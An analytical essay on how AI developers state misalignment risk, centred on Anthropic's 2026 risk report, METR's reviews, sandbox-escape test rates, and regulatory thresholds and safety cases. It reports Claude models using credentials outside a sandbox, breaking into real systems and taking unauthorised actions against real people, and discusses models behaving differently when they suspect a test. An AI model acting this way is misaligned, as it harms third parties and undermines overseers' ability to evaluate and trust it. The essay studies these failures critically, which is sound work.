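In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, lists the three dangers the report covers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" for models that existed on 15 July, up from "very low" in its previous rating. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change.

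Anthropic had used similar words before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In another update, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than before. Readers can tell from this sequence that the company thinks the danger is growing, but not how fast, or whether "low" means one in 20 or one in 2,000. Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about what "a serious possibility" meant even after drafting the sentence together, and readers of a risk report have less information than they did.

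The rating rests on a written argument, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides into eight claims.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment, unknown to the company, pervades a model | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
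| 5. Mitigations would prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6. Mitigations would prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Without numbers, it is hard to tell how separate lines of evidence combine. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It says that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely", two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

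Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, that each figure is what someone starting from even odds would conclude from that piece of evidence alone, and that the four pieces of evidence are independent. The combined odds are then 1/4 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/4, a probability of about 1.1%. But all four might depend on one assumption, such as that Anthropic would recognise severe misalignment if it saw it. Together they might then be no stronger than the strongest one alone, which gives 20%. If mitigations work 60% of the time, the chance of misalignment that gets past them is about 0.5% in the first case and 8% in the second. These numbers are invented, but the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from whether the evidence is independent, which a reader can overlook when the estimates are given in words.

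### Agreement for a different reason

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

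The two sides reached the same verdict for different reasons, much as David Wallace and the anonymous engineer did when they both gave Carlsmith's argument 2%. Someone who saw only the verdicts would wrongly think that an independent expert had confirmed Anthropic's rating. The reason for a low rating matters as soon as the company trains another model. A rating that depends on good safeguards might still hold for a more capable model if the safeguards keep up, but one that depends on limited capabilities can't be assumed to.

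The reviewers could find this difference because Anthropic had written out its argument and addressed separately what models can do, what they are inclined to do, and what would stop them. This benefit came from the process of setting out the argument and did not require a probability. If Anthropic had published only the word "low", the reviewers could have accepted or rejected it but would have had trouble saying which part of the reasoning they doubted.

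Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report could therefore have come away more reassured than someone who had seen everything. No number was involved, but a word such as "low" can also give false assurance. Such an error is harder to catch than one in a number, because no later count of incidents can show that "low" was wrong by a factor of ten.

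It is also unclear whether the rating changed Anthropic's decisions. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model, but that the company was not slowing development broadly. Neither shows what Anthropic would have done if it had kept the rating at "very low".

### A speed-up of just under two

Reviewers could do more with another part of the same report, which contained a quantity. Anthropic considers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, since AI that improves AI could make the other dangers arrive sooner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate it gave METR was just below two. Anthropic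 thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

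Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate but misleading, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet two". A sharp boundary encourages this kind of reporting, but it also gave METR something to recalculate, which the word "low" did not.

Whether research has sped up by a factor of two can depend on whether the definition counts all the acceleration or only AI's share. In a letter to a UK House of Commons committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, summarised METR's later finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI, though with substantial uncertainty. If AI caused more than half of the extra speed but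 not all of it, its contribution is a factor of between 1.5 and 2.

### From 39% to 3.1%

Test results look more solid than expert judgment because they are counts. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 39% for the older Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

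One doubt about the 3.1% is sampling error, the chance that a different set of similar scenarios would have given a different rate. If Anthropic had used only 100 scenarios for each model, three failures would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 8%, and 39 failures with a rate of 30% to 49%. These ranges are far apart, so chance would be unlikely to explain the improvement over Mythos 5. To distinguish a difference as small as that between 3.1% and 3.3% from chance, testers would need about 60,000 scenarios per model, with separate scenarios for each.

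AI risk figures often come from small samples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for the same exercise could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

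The other doubt is whether behaviour in the test represents behaviour in use, and testing more scenarios can't remove it. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the scenarios as likely tests.

| | Share of scenarios | Failures if suspicion makes no difference | Failures if a suspicious model always behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspects a test | 90% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Model does not | 10% | 3.1% | 31% |
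| All scenarios | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

When the model in the last column suspects nothing, it is almost as dangerous as Mythos 5 was on average. Testers would observe 3.1% in both cases, and running a million scenarios would only make that figure more precise. They could compare the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not, but a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways.

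The example is extreme, but it is common for a model to suspect that it is being tested. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's 3.1% comes from a different test, so the two figures can't be combined.

Suspicion could also raise the rate, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be more reckless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. However, when the UK institute replayed its own incident and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person, the attack rate did not fall.

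Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The replays alone are not enough to resolve the disagreement, because the two changes occurred together. A buyer who compares 39% with 3.1% and concludes that the new model is 13 times as safe is assuming that training explains the entire improvement.

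Touzet and colleagues point out that test scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. Even if the 3.1% rate carried over perfectly to real use, calculating the expected harm would also require estimates of how often a model in real use meets a weak sandbox and what it could damage after leaving one.

### What the rules ask companies to estimate

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to build scenarios of how "systemic" risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks, could lead to harm, and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They can give the estimate in words or numbers, such as a score of "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages paired with a range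 of damage in euros.

Signatories must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that they set in advance and justify. These are normally tiers defined by what a model can do, and companies may add estimates of risk. They must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for abilities discovered later. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before proceeding, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model.

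A company could therefore meet the duty to estimate risk using much the same vocabulary as Anthropic. Requiring the company to fix its criteria first is probably more useful, because it makes it harder to look at a result and then decide it is good enough.

This arrangement resembles the advice of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable, such as a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is defined by an ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds,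 and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Suppose experts think a new model would raise the chance of such an attack by somewhere between 0.2 and 5 points. That range includes the one-point limit, so the estimate can't show whether the model would exceed it. But the experts may agree that the increase would approach one point only if the model could break into defended networks unaided, and testers can check whether it can. The risk threshold then informs the decision by helping to identify what to test, but it doesn't determine the decision alone. US nuclear regulators use estimates of core damage in a similar way.

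Later proposals differ on how much authority to give risk estimates. The EU Code makes capabilities the default and risk estimates optional, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. Touzet and colleagues would give the estimates more authority. In one framework they suggest, companies model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set. Koessler and colleagues also expected risk thresholds to play a more direct role if estimates became more reliable. Nobody has yet shown that the estimates have improved in this way, since SaferAI's detailed models have not been compared with real attacks.

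OpenAI instead introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Like Anthropic's eight claims, a safety case is appealing because critics can challenge it one step at a time.

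Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not try to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely and how bad each would be. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, not to be replaced by them. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, for example, did not deal properly with the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Because they were arguing for a conclusion they already held, writing the case did not show them the aircraft's dangers.

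### Who chooses the words and the limits

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They argue that nuclear and defence engineers must show that a system meets risk limits that society has accepted, while AI companies and the organisations around them have replaced the established methods and terms with ill-defined ones and have in effect set their own limits. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where they think this will lead to weaker standards than other weapons and infrastructure have to meet.

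In British nuclear regulation, an operator submits a "safety case" to a regulator who can refuse permission. A company that reviews its own safety case uses the same term without that protection.

Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, has almost the opposite complaint. He examined prominent sets of AI principles and found that about a third relied on risk without adequately explaining how to measure it under uncertainty. He fears that officials and programmers will prefer whatever can be calculated, because computer code needs exact rules. He thinks quantification offers "false certainty" about a technology that changes quickly and affects places differently. The choice of method also determines which harms count and which experts are heard. He would prefer that people with different interests debate the risks in words, though he accepts that the results would be less predictable.

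Budish is right that a probability of catastrophe can't determine how much unfairness a society should tolerate, or who should bear it. His argument is less persuasive on questions such as whether a model will help someone attack a power station, where people can agree about the harm and still need to know how likely it is. Using words instead of numbers also doesn't guarantee the debate he wants, since Anthropic's ratings are qualitative and the company still chose the words, the bands and the evidence.

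Words are also easier to reinterpret than numbers. Nobody outside the company can say what would have forced Anthropic to write "moderate" in August, whereas "not yet by a factor of 2" gave METR a claim to dispute. But numbers offer only limited protection, because whoever sets a threshold can move it. Anthropic's report lists how its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report. The new thresholds may be better, but readers could judge that more easily if the company gave its result under both the old and new ones.

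A clear threshold is of little use if crossing it has no consequences. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but the more freedom a company keeps in how it responds, the less anyone can predict from its risk rating what it will do.

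Touzet and colleagues propose combining fixed rules with risk estimates for AI. They examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each sets firm requirements for unacceptable events and uses probabilities for the remaining risks. A prohibition would not depend on anyone's estimate, so a company could not escape it by arguing that a risk was 0.1% rather than 1%.

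Engineers can't yet guarantee how a large neural network will behave, so Touzet and colleagues also call for research on AI systems whose properties people can prove. In the meantime, firm rules can apply to what the company does. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for part of September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, and now trains its frontier models without live access. An inspector can check whether a company follows such a rule without estimating a probability. But the rule can still fail. Anthropic's testers also mistakenly believed that their models had no internet access.

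### Ranges, assumptions, reviewers and dates

Giving a range is the easiest safeguard, and experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that it reduces trust only slightly. There is much less evidence that the ranges will be wide enough. The reactor study gave a range of a factor of five either way, but the Lewis review, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set up, found that this greatly understated the uncertainty. Publishing the count behind a test result is a simple improvement because "nine of 43 runs", unlike "21%", shows readers how small the sample is. A range for sampling error can still mislead if it omits the doubt about whether the test resembles real use, which is probably the larger source of uncertainty for Mythos 5.2.

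Naming assumptions helps with that second doubt. Anthropic listed four limitations of its misalignment argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. A reader who knows about the first limitation can give less weight to a good result from a model that may have recognised the test. But people can list only the assumptions they have noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company revised one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic had based the earlier rating on the unchecked assumption that this safeguard was working.

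The evidence for outside review is stronger, because reviewers have repeatedly changed what Anthropic published. Anthropic and METR revised both the pilot report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as they exchanged drafts. In March 2026 METR reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. It found that the argument did not adequately support a rating of "very low", and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version.

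Preparing for a review can expose problems before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three break-ins. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also published a review, written by Claude, of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review might catch a gap in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude is hiding something.

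The value of a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues call theirs "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

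Giving reviewers better access has not given everyone else better evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. When the Commons committee asked about the redactions, White replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders had the same trouble auditing nuclear risk assessments in 2000.

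In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that this gets the priorities wrong. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so a verdict from an evaluator adds little, and that investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. This would also let other scientists judge the investigators. The proposal seems right for most evidence about safeguards and incidents, but it is harder to apply to research methods that competitors could copy, since publishing those might hasten the danger that the evaluators are measuring.

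Finally, a rating needs an expiry date. The EU Code asks companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over one-off reviews of single models. Regular reports let readers see Anthropic's rating move from "very low" to "low". NASA's experience with the shuttle's foam, which became more dangerous after analysts had ranked the tiles, suggests that a change in the system is a better reason to reassess than a set date. Anthropic's August report described models as they stood on 15 July. METR published its reviews of that report on 20 October and 5 November, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.
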